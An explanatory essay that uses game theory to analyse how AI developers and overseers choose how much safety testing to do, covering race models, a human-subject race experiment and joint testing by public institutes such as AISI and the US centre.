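# AI Developers, Regulators and Safety Testing as Games

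## The actors, their choices and the games these can form

Safety testing checks, before or during an AI model's release, whether the model can cause serious harm, such as by helping someone break into computer systems or make a weapon. A developer is a company that trains or releases AI models and chooses how much testing to do. An overseer is a regulator, public testing institute, private auditor or any other outside body that tests, audits or regulates developers. Developers and overseers decide separately how much to spend, and each one's best choice depends on what the others choose. Game theory, the mathematics of such interdependent choices, provides a compact notation for describing them and a method for working out their outcomes.

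### What each side gains and loses

To test a model, a developer has to pay for staff time, computing power and outside experts. Testing also delays the release, which can cost more than the tests if a rival wins the customers first. If the tests find a serious fault, the developer has to repair, restrict or shelve the model, and loses more revenue. In return, the developer avoids some accidents and the resulting lawsuits, and it may earn a reputation that cautious customers will pay for. But it bears only part of the harm that a faulty model does. Much of that harm may fall on people who never bought anything from the company, and some of it on rival developers, since one company's disaster can make customers suspicious of the whole industry.

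An overseer has a limited budget for testing and competes with developers to hire specialists. Its payoffs depend on what kind of body it is. A public institute succeeds when no harm occurs, and is blamed if it misses a dangerous model or delays a harmless one. A private auditor earns a fee, which may come from the company whose model it examines, and risks its reputation if it passes a bad model.

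The public has a lot at stake in these games but makes no choices in them. People outside the industry suffer the accidents. They also pay for testing through taxes and higher prices, and wait longer for useful products. A two-player payoff table omits the public's payoffs, so an outcome that suits both players can still be bad overall.

Players act on what they expect, rightly or wrongly. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay on two states racing to develop AI, computes each side's payoff as the benefit it anticipates minus the harm it anticipates, each weighted by the probability that side assigns to it. Under this approach, two developers with the same model and market could have quite different payoffs because only one thinks the model is harmless.

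### Reading a payoff table

Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to release competing models. Each chooses between full and reduced testing without knowing the other's choice.

| | B tests fully | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| A cuts corners | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher is better, and the units are arbitrary. If both test, both release late but sell products that people trust. If only A cuts corners, A reaches the market first and gets 6, while B has paid for its tests, arrives late and gets 1. If both cut corners, they are fairly likely to cause an accident that spoils the market for both.

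Game theorists call the two choices cooperating (here, testing fully) and defecting (cutting corners), and use four letters for a player's payoffs. R is the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, T the payoff for defecting alone and S the payoff for cooperating alone. In this table T = 6, R = 4, S = 1 and P = 0.

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If B tests, A's best response is to cut corners, since 6 is more than 4. If B cuts corners, A's best response is to test, since 1 is more than 0. A dominant choice is a best response whatever the other player does, and A has none here. If P were 2 instead of 0, cutting corners would become dominant.

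A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. The table has two equilibria, and in each, one developer tests while the other cuts corners. It is not an equilibrium for both to test, because either developer could raise its payoff from 4 to 6 by cutting corners.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the players randomise. Suppose B tests with probability p. A then expects 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p from testing and 6p from cutting corners, and the two are equal when p = 1/3. So if B tests a third of the time, A has no reason to prefer either choice, and if A also tests a third of the time, B is in the same position. In this equilibrium both developers cut corners in four plays out of nine, and each expects a payoff of 2, half of what they would get if both tested. (Nobody has to picture a company rolling dice. The probability can stand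 for a rival's uncertainty about what the company will do.)

### Four orderings of the payoffs

The table above is a game of chicken, with T > R > S > P. Each developer wants the other to do the testing, but would rather test alone than have nobody test. The game has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither developer randomises. Exactly one developer tests in each, and A and B both prefer the equilibrium in which the other tests.

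Now raise P from 0 to 2, perhaps because most of the damage from an accident falls on outsiders.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B tests fully | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| A cuts corners | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

The ordering is T > R > P > S. Cutting corners gives A a higher payoff whether B tests (6 against 4) or not (2 against 1). The same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is that both cut corners and get 2, although each would get 4 if both tested. According to *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), this game differs from chicken only in whether P or S is larger. A developer that sees its rival cutting corners will do the same if P is larger, but will test if S is larger. The case for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma requires only that each player know its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*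 (1997) points out.

In a stag hunt R is the highest payoff and S the lowest. The name comes from a fable about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The encyclopedia's own example has these numbers:

| Stag hunt | B tests fully | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A cuts corners | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Developers would be in this position if testing benefited them only when everyone did it, for example because customers would shun the whole industry after one company's accident. The game has two pure equilibria, one where both players test and one where both cut corners, and both players prefer the first. If B tests with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p from testing and 3 from cutting corners whatever B does, so A should test only if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to test. In the mixed equilibrium, each player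 tests with probability 75%.

A player with no idea what the other will do might treat both choices as equally likely. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the better bet on that assumption. In a stag hunt, mutual defection is risk-dominant when T + P > R + S, as in the table (6 against 4). If cutting corners were worth 1 instead of 3, mutual testing would be risk-dominant, because A would do better by testing whenever the chance that B tests was above 25%. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes mutual defection in the stag hunt as risk-dominant without any such condition, but with its payoffs (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, and T starting from 1) this is true only when T exceeds 2.

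Deadlock has the ordering T > P > R > S. Exchanging R and P in the prisoner's dilemma above produces an example:

| Deadlock | B tests fully | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 2, 2 | 1, 6 |
| A cuts corners | 6, 1 | 4, 4 |

Cutting corners is again the dominant strategy, so both developers do it, but now they also prefer the result to mutual testing. There is no dilemma between them, though there may well be one for everybody else if the developers find testing so unattractive because other people would suffer the accidents.

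The outcome of these games can change when one developer moves first and the other sees the move. In the stag hunt, both developers test, because A knows that B's best response to testing is to test. In the prisoner's dilemma, both still cut corners, because that is B's best response to either move and A knows it. In chicken, the first mover gains by cutting corners, because the other's best response is then to test. A developer's announcement that it has completed its tests could therefore lead a rival to test, have no effect on the rival or lead it to cut corners, depending on how the developers rank the four possible outcomes.

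A description in words often leaves that ordering open. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of test scenarios for language models, used a language model to match entries from a catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. The model classified 604 of the 1,612 entries as involving real strategic interaction and matched each of these to three games on average. Its instructions called for generous matching, so the average is probably too high. Still, anyone who calls a race between developers a prisoner's dilemma is making a claim about payoffs and needs to argue for it.

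### Greed and fear

Two subtractions do most of the sorting. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines greed as T − R, what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and fear as P − S, what it saves by not being the only one to cooperate. With the numbers used above:

| Game | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | R against P | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | +2 | +1 | R higher | both cut corners |
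| Chicken | +2 | −1 | R higher | one tests, the other does not |
| Stag hunt | −1 | +3 | R higher | both test; both cut corners |
| Deadlock | +4 | +3 | P higher | both cut corners |

The signs of greed and fear distinguish the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt from one another. Both are positive in deadlock as well as in the prisoner's dilemma, so telling those two games apart requires comparing R with P. The sizes of greed and fear determine the probability of testing in the mixed equilibrium of chicken and the stag hunt. That probability is fear divided by (fear − greed), which gives the 1/3 and the 3/4 found earlier. Changing a payoff changes greed or fear, and a subsidy for testing lowers both because it raises R and S together.

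If greed and fear are both negative, testing is the dominant strategy and the players have no problem to solve. This case is easy to mistake for a stag hunt, in which a player that doubts the other will cooperate has a good reason to defect, and the whole difficulty is removing that doubt. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* makes this mistake when it calls cooperation the dominant strategy in a stag hunt. In its worked example, one state gets 0.19 from cooperating and −4.81 from defecting if its rival cooperates, and −4.91 from cooperating and −10.1 from defecting if its rival defects. Cooperating is better for that state in both cases, and the same is true for its rival.

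The prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt are usually grouped together as "social dilemmas". *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) lists three conditions for a social dilemma: R exceeds both P and S, greed or fear is positive, and 2R exceeds T + S, so the pair earns more in total when both cooperate than when only one does. Deadlock does not qualify because R does not exceed P. Some versions of chicken do not meet the third condition. For example, if one good set of tests serves both developers, a second set adds little besides cost, so the total is highest when only one developer tests.

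### When the players are not alike

All the tables so far are symmetric: exchange A and B and the payoffs stay the same. That is a special case. By the count that Cobben and colleagues use, there are 144 strategically distinct two-by-two games in which players rank all four outcomes without ties, and only 12 of them are symmetric. Two rival developers may come close to symmetry. A developer and an overseer seldom do, because they have different budgets and different information, and above all because they want different things. The developer earns revenue from the release and a public overseer does not. Here is a developer with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma facing an institute that cares mainly about avoided harm:

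| | Institute tests fully | Institute cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests fully | 4, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Developer cuts corners | 6, 2 | 2, 0 |

The institute's dominant choice is to test, which gets it 5 rather than 4 if the developer also tests, and 2 rather than 0 if the developer cuts corners. The developer's dominant choice is to cut corners. The institute therefore tests alone and gets 2, while the developer gets 6, its best possible result. Mutual testing would give the institute 5, so it has reason to complain. But the two do not share a dilemma, because the developer would do worse under mutual testing.

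Suppose instead that the institute can learn little without the developer's help, so testing alone pays it −1 rather than 2. The institute now has the payoffs of a stag hunt, and prefers to test if the developer does and to cut corners otherwise. Cutting corners is dominant only for the developer, but the institute can work that out and so cuts corners too. They get 2 and 0, when mutual testing would have given them 4 and 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma, because it depends on the institute knowing the developer's payoffs and expecting it to act on them.

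Cobben and colleagues defend their restriction to symmetric games by arguing that a regulator and a firm, despite their difference in power, face the same problem of whether to cooperate under uncertainty. That argument is reasonable when both sides rank the outcomes in the same order. In the table above they rank them differently, and a symmetric model would not show that the developer is content with the result.

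The standard asymmetric case is the inspection game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) defines it as a game in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is following rules that it has an incentive to break. The inspector would rather not spend resources checking a party that complies, and that party would rather not comply if nobody checks, so the basic version has no pure-strategy equilibrium and both sides randomise.

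### Strategies that spread by success

Evolutionary game theory drops the assumption, made so far in this section, that players know their payoffs and calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes its simplest models, in which members of a large population meet at random, each follows a fixed strategy, and strategies with above-average payoffs become more common. Among companies, this would happen through imitation or because less successful ones close. In the best-known version, the replicator dynamics, the share of players who test grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between testers' average payoff and the whole population's. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, testers die out. With the chicken payoffs, the population settles at one third testers, the same fraction as in the mixed equilibrium, because testing has a higher payoff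 than cutting corners when testers are rarer than that and a lower one when they are more common. With the stag hunt payoffs, the result depends on the starting share. If more than 75% of players test at the start, everyone ends up testing, and if fewer do, no one does. The assumption of a large population fits poorly when only a few companies train the most capable models, but assuming that they copy what worked for a rival may be more realistic than assuming perfect calculation.

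## Two competing developers that can skip safety work

Commentators often describe competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers who derived the order of the four payoffs from more basic quantities, such as the size of the prize and the chance of a disaster, have arrived at different games. Several of them wrote about countries, but their algebra also applies to companies choosing between full testing and a faster release.

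### The RAND model and the reply to it

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk mitigation, without knowing the other's choice. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country also reduces both countries' payoffs by c, the expected harm from uncontrolled AI,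 misuse or conflict.

With the baseline pace as cooperation, the payoffs are:

- R = (A + B)/2
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c
- P = (A + B)/2 − c

If a country accelerates and its rival does not, its expected prize rises by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which we can call g. Greed (T − R) is then g − c, and fear (P − S) is g. Fear is always positive, so a country does better to accelerate if its rival does. Greed is positive only if g is larger than c, meaning that the better chance of winning is worth more than the harm. Despite the report's title, the model produces a prisoner's dilemma only in that case. If g is smaller than c, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call by the broader term "coordination game".

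Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that g = 2. A harm of c = 1 gives T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3, a prisoner's dilemma. A harm of c = 3 gives R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both Nash equilibria in the stag hunt, but with c = 3 a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so (the threshold is g/c). Mutual acceleration remains risk-dominant until c is more than twice g, so Abraham and colleagues slightly overstate the stability of mutual restraint when they describe it as no less stable than mutual acceleration.

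A common reply is that the possible harm is far too large for the race to be a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple model of this argument, each player either builds a very powerful AI or refrains. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. If anyone builds, there is a probability q of a catastrophe that costs each player D. Otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses W. A lone builder wins, and if both build, each is equally likely to win. So R = 0, T = (1 − q)W − qD, S = −(1 − q)W − qD, and P = −qD. Fear is (1 − q)W, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. Greed is (1 − q)W − qD, which turns negative once q exceeds W/(W + D), and the prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt. This threshold is 50% for players who think catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if they think it is nine times as bad, and 1% if they think it is 99 times as bad.

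This is the RAND model with (1 − q)W in place of g and qD in place of c. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether decision-makers put the harm above or below the threshold. Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the risks and can verify each other's conduct. The reply argues that a fairly modest fear of catastrophe makes an agreement to refrain self-enforcing, provided that each side is sure the other will comply. If D is nine times W, building stays risk-dominant until q reaches 2/11, or about 18%. Between 10% and 18%, an agreement is therefore possible, but a player who is simply unsure what its rival will do will build.

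The prisoner's dilemma looks more plausible for a company deciding how much to test than it does in arguments about catastrophe. Here q is only the extra risk from skipping the tests, and D is only what the company itself would lose, since its shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. Suppose that skipping tests adds two percentage points to the chance of an accident that would bankrupt the company, and that winning the race would double its value. Then D equals W, and q would have to be 50% rather than 2% to remove the temptation to skip them. Executives who also count their own lives, or everybody's, as possible losses could decide differently with the same q.

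### What a lone careful player achieves

The RAND model cannot produce a game of chicken, which Abraham and colleagues judge unrealistic for AGI. In chicken greed is positive and fear negative, but in this model greed (g − c) is always smaller than fear (g). This follows from one assumption, that a single accelerating country causes all the harm, so a country that holds back alone prevents none of it. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work might change, and changing it can produce chicken. Suppose that in the example above the harm is 1 if one country accelerates and 4 if both do. T, R and S are then 7, 6 and 3, and P falls to 2, which makes the game chicken. In general, if the harm is c₁ with one accelerating country and c₂ with two, the game is chicken whenever g lies between c₁ and c₂ − c₁.

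*A Theory of International AI Coordination*, a 2018 essay, models two states that each decide whether to keep to a joint safety regime. The regime survives unless both defect, so a state that defects alone still receives its share of the regime's benefits and also has a project of its own. Let v be what a state expects its own project to be worth, benefits minus harms, and let r be the same figure for the regime. The essay's formulas then reduce to a greed of v and a fear of v − r.

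As long as the regime is worth something, greed is larger than fear, the reverse of the RAND model. The game is chicken when v is positive but smaller than r, as in the essay's example with v = 0.5 and r = 3.6. When v is larger than r, it is a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, depending on how much harm the state expects from its rival's project. A stag hunt can't occur, because it requires negative greed and positive fear. Different numbers therefore wouldn't have turned the essay's supposed stag hunt, in which cooperating is actually the dominant choice, into a real one.

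Which assumption fits depends on the harm that safety testing is meant to prevent. If an untested model could be stolen and used to make a weapon, the other developer's careful testing of a different model would not undo the damage, so the RAND assumption is about right. If the danger is that customers stop trusting AI products altogether, one reliable supplier may be enough to sustain the market, and the game may be chicken. The same two developers could be in different games for different risks.

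*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists five factors that make cooperation between companies more likely, without committing to one of the four games. Four of the factors correspond to payoffs: large shared gains from cooperation (a high R), large shared losses from mutual defection (a low P), little gain from exploiting a cooperator (a low T) and little to lose from being exploited (a high S). The fifth is trust, which is useless in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma but can decide the outcome of a stag hunt. Anyone who proposes building trust between developers therefore assumes either that greed is negative or that the game will be repeated.

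Askell and colleagues state two assumptions behind their claim that the developers face a dilemma. The first is that the companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, which means that R exceeds P. Askell and colleagues believe this of many companies. If it is false, the developers are in a deadlock and would gain nothing by cooperating. The second is that the first company to market gains at least a moderate advantage. This can come from patents and secrecy, from customers who find it hard to switch, or from early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. But the second company can copy the first one's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the regulations are clear, and some studies of other industries find that late movers often do better. Askell and colleagues don't predict which effect is larger in AI, and they call their analysis one of the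 more pessimistic scenarios. If being first is worth little, T shrinks and so does the pressure to skip tests. They also point out that a leader far ahead of its nearest rival has less reason to trade safety for speed.

### A race in rounds

The payoffs so far ignore the income companies earn from selling products while they race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a race model that includes this income, with a version for more than two teams. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler form for two developers, as follows.

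The market for AI products is worth b in every round, and the developers divide it in proportion to their speeds. A developer that takes safety precautions pays c and moves at speed 1. One that ignores them pays nothing and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1. Two developers that make the same choice split the market equally, so each gets b/2 − c if both are safe and b/2 if both are unsafe. If only one is safe, their speeds add up to s + 1, so the safe developer gets b/(s + 1) − c and the unsafe one gets sb/(s + 1).

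With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the table for one round is:

| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The order is T > P > R > S, a deadlock, for any positive c and any s above 1. Skipping safety work causes no harm within a round, and two unsafe developers share the same market as two safe ones while saving the cost of safety, so P − R is always c. Greed and fear both equal c + b(s − 1)/(2(s + 1)), here 1.4, so skipping safety work is the dominant choice throughout that range.

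This affects a well-known remedy, the threat of retaliation. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a repeated version of their own game, in which the countries earn interim returns in each round until AGI arrives. They show that if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, two countries can hold each other to the baseline pace by each threatening to accelerate for ever if the other accelerates once. The threat works only if mutual restraint earns more per round than mutual acceleration. In the table above, restraint earns 1 and acceleration earns 2, so both developers would prefer the punishment as far as income during the race is concerned. That income also raises the temptation to deviate. If the countries fix their pace in advance and each round passes without AGI with probability p, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when (g − c)(1 − p)/p is less than the interim return from mutual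 restraint minus the interim return from accelerating alone (c is again the shared harm). With the returns in the table, that difference is 1 − 2.4, or −1.4. For p = 0.9, the harm would have to exceed g by more than 12.6 for mutual restraint to be an equilibrium.

Any benefit from safety must therefore come at the end of the race. In Han and colleagues' model, the race lasts W rounds on average at safe speed (W now being a number of rounds). Whoever finishes first wins a prize B, which developers share if they finish together. An unsafe winner has a probability q of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. If the prize is so large that the income from each round hardly matters, two safe developers get a payoff of 1/2 each per round, measured in units of B/W. When a safe developer faces an unsafe one, the safe developer loses the race and gets 0. The unsafe one wins the whole prize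 s times sooner, if no disaster happens, so its expected payoff is (1 − q)s. Two unsafe developers get (1 − q)s/2 each.

Comparing these payoffs divides the possible values of q into three regions. Both developers prefer mutual safety to mutual risk-taking if 1/2 exceeds (1 − q)s/2, that is, if q is above 1 − 1/s. To find out which behaviour will spread, Han and colleagues use an evolutionary model with a finite population, in which developers occasionally try a strategy at random. A large population spends most of its time at the risk-dominant strategy. Safety is risk-dominant if R + S exceeds T + P, which means that 1/2 exceeds 3(1 − q)s/2, or that q is above 1 − 1/(3s). In region III, below the first boundary, the developers take risks and are jointly better off for it. In region I, above the second boundary, they act safely and prefer mutual safety. Region II, between the two boundaries,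 is the only one where the population settles on risk-taking although everyone would earn more if all were safe.

The regions do not line up neatly with the games of the previous section. Greed is positive when (1 − q)s exceeds 1/2, and fear is positive whenever q is below 1. For s = 1.5 this gives:

| Risk of disaster, q | Region | Game |
|---|---|---|
| below 33% | III | deadlock |
| 33% to 67% | II | prisoner's dilemma |
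| 67% to 78% | II | stag hunt, risk-taking is risk-dominant |
| above 78% | I | stag hunt, safety is risk-dominant |

So even in this one model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only for a middle range of risks. In *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, Han, Santos and colleagues say that where the dilemma arises depends most on the time it takes to win and the speed gained by ignoring safety. With s = 3, region II is narrower and starts at a much higher risk, running from 67% to 89%. They also concede that the data needed to estimate the risk and the speed gain are usually missing early in a technology's development, when a regulator would most want them.

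Han and colleagues conclude that only region II calls for intervention, and they study rewards and punishments there. This is hard to accept for AI, because the model leaves out harm to the public. It measures social welfare as the developers' average payoff, and a disaster only takes away the gains of the developer that took the risk. If a disaster also harmed the public, society would want safe development at lower values of q, and the lower boundary of region II would move down. The developers would behave the same way, since their own payoffs would not change. With s = 1.5, a technology that had a 30% chance of causing a disaster with many victims would be in region III, where the model gives no reason to intervene.

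### The race with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played the race for money. Each participant played a company with one competitor. In every round both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The round payoffs were those in the table above, 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length of a race was nine rounds. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out its earnings from the race. The probability of the setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied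 by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe expect 50 + 9 × 2 = 68, reduced by the risk of a setback. Mutual safety is therefore better for both once the maximum risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, or 13.2%. Below that the whole race is a deadlock, like each of its rounds, and above it there is a social dilemma. (The corresponding boundary in the model of Han and colleagues was 33% for the same speed gain. It is lower here because unsafe players do not finish the race any sooner. If both are unsafe, all they gain is the nine points that safety would have cost them.)

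A player who is always Unsafe against an always Safe opponent expects 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 points before the risk, and the opponent gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. The payoffs for the three groups work out as follows:

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | stag hunt, Unsafe is risk-dominant |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | stag hunt, Safe is risk-dominant |

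With only these two strategies, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk is between 13.2% and 51.5%, and Safe becomes dominant above 92.1%. None of the three groups played a prisoner's dilemma in this sense, so the experiment provides little evidence about the game that people most often compare the AI race to.

Players can also react to each other, which changes the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the opponent's previous move, one starting with Safe and one with Unsafe. Always choosing Safe is then not an equilibrium in any of the three groups. An opponent can choose Unsafe once, copy from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this costs it a 10% chance of a setback and raises its expected payoff from 59 to about 99. At 10% and 60% the equilibrium strategies start with Unsafe, and against each other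 they stay there. At 90% the only equilibrium strategy is to start with Safe and copy. Part of its strength is an oddity of the rules: against an unsafe opponent it remains half a step behind, and losers never face a setback. (In the earlier model of Han and colleagues, adding a copying strategy that starts with Safe made no difference.)

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people on Prolific. After dropouts, timeouts and failed comprehension tests, 338 remained in the main regressions, with 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe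 in 56% of decisions in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The first null result is more surprising, because the risk-dominant choice switches from Unsafe to Safe between 60% and 90%, as does the equilibrium with copying strategies, yet participants in the two groups behaved almost identically. After seeing this, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group, where 64% of choices were Unsafe. The difference from the other two groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for participants' characteristics. The groups also differed in more than risk level, since the 10% sessions took place later and 67 of their 97 participants were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group. An evolutionary model with four strategies reproduces the pattern across the three groups, but the best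 fit has weak selection and a lot of random behaviour, which pulls any prediction towards 50%.

After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was a link between a participant's choice and the opponent's last move. In a regression without interaction terms, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This resembles the tit-for-tat play common in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. The evidence is weaker in the type of mixed-effects regression that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows each pair of players its own general level of unsafe play. There the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players took a lot of risks throughout.

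The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being behind was associated with more Unsafe choices, but this association is significant in only one of the two versions of the full regression (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were instead estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again. A player's position in the race also depends partly on earlier choices, since choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han state that these are associations found after the fact, not estimates of cause and effect.

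The participants' choices do show that people may not play the equilibrium of a race even when they know every payoff. In the 90% group they chose Unsafe more than half the time, although two players who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7 points each instead of 59. In the 10% group they chose Safe in more than a third of decisions, although Unsafe was better for them both individually and jointly. A company has analysts, lawyers and a board to correct such mistakes, and it has billions of pounds at stake rather than two pounds. But it has to guess the payoffs, which the participants could read off a screen, so it is not obvious that a company would come closer to the equilibrium.

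The experiment cannot show that competition makes developers less careful, because every participant had a competitor. Showing that would require a comparison group of people who developed the technology alone or had no prize to race for. The setbacks also fell only on the player who had taken the risk, so no one had to weigh a lead in the race against harm to outsiders or a regulator's reaction to that harm. Participants learned after each round exactly what their competitor had done, whereas developers seldom know how thoroughly a rival has tested a model before release. If developers do copy each other, they copy what they believe about the other's testing, so a false rumour that a rival has skimped on testing could have the same effect as a true one.

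## A developer and a public institute that share the work of testing

A developer can also test a model jointly with a public institute. Each may hope that the other will do more of the work, though they don't compete for customers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run such tests with the leading developers. In 2026 the US government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Here, "the US centre" refers to it under either name.

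### What each side brings

NIST, the standards agency that houses the US centre, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers learn little about how well a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to help with one. The statement announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government staff evaluate models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024, which they renegotiated. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

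The institutes bring staff, test environments and knowledge that companies lack. The US agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from across the government can take part. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the centre's national security expertise complements the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

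A test that AISI published in December 2026 shows how much work testing can involve. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that an AI model has to break into without human help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with an American security company, SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run with their safeguards switched off. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), while the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so nearly all the expense came before the first run. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, admitted in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en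 gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that the institute had expected the test to stay difficult for much longer. An institute that wants to keep up with the models therefore has to pay to build new tests repeatedly.

Taxpayers fund both institutes. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. NIST's statement mentions no payment between the centre and the developers, which suggests that each side pays its own expenses. The developer would then pay for its engineers' time and bear any delay to the release.

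Either the developer or the institute can hold something back. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The US centre has no statutory authority either, according to The Next Web. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release. By October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in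 The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

An institute can keep its methods secret from developers, or its findings from the public. The US centre has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August, the Associated Press reported. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

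### Three ways the contributions can combine

Suppose that each side gives up 3 arbitrary units of payoff when it contributes to a test. Both sides benefit from the test's findings, whether or not they contributed. The game then depends on how much one contribution is worth without the other.

| How the contributions combine | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contribution is worth 2 to both sides | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | prisoner's dilemma |
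| The test is worth 4 to each side but needs both contributions | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 | stag hunt |
| Either side alone can produce a test worth 4 to each, and joint work splits the cost | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | chicken |

In the first row, a contributor gives up 3 for something worth only 2 to itself, although it is worth 4 to the pair. Each side does better by leaving the work to the other, so neither contributes, and each gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get if both contributed.

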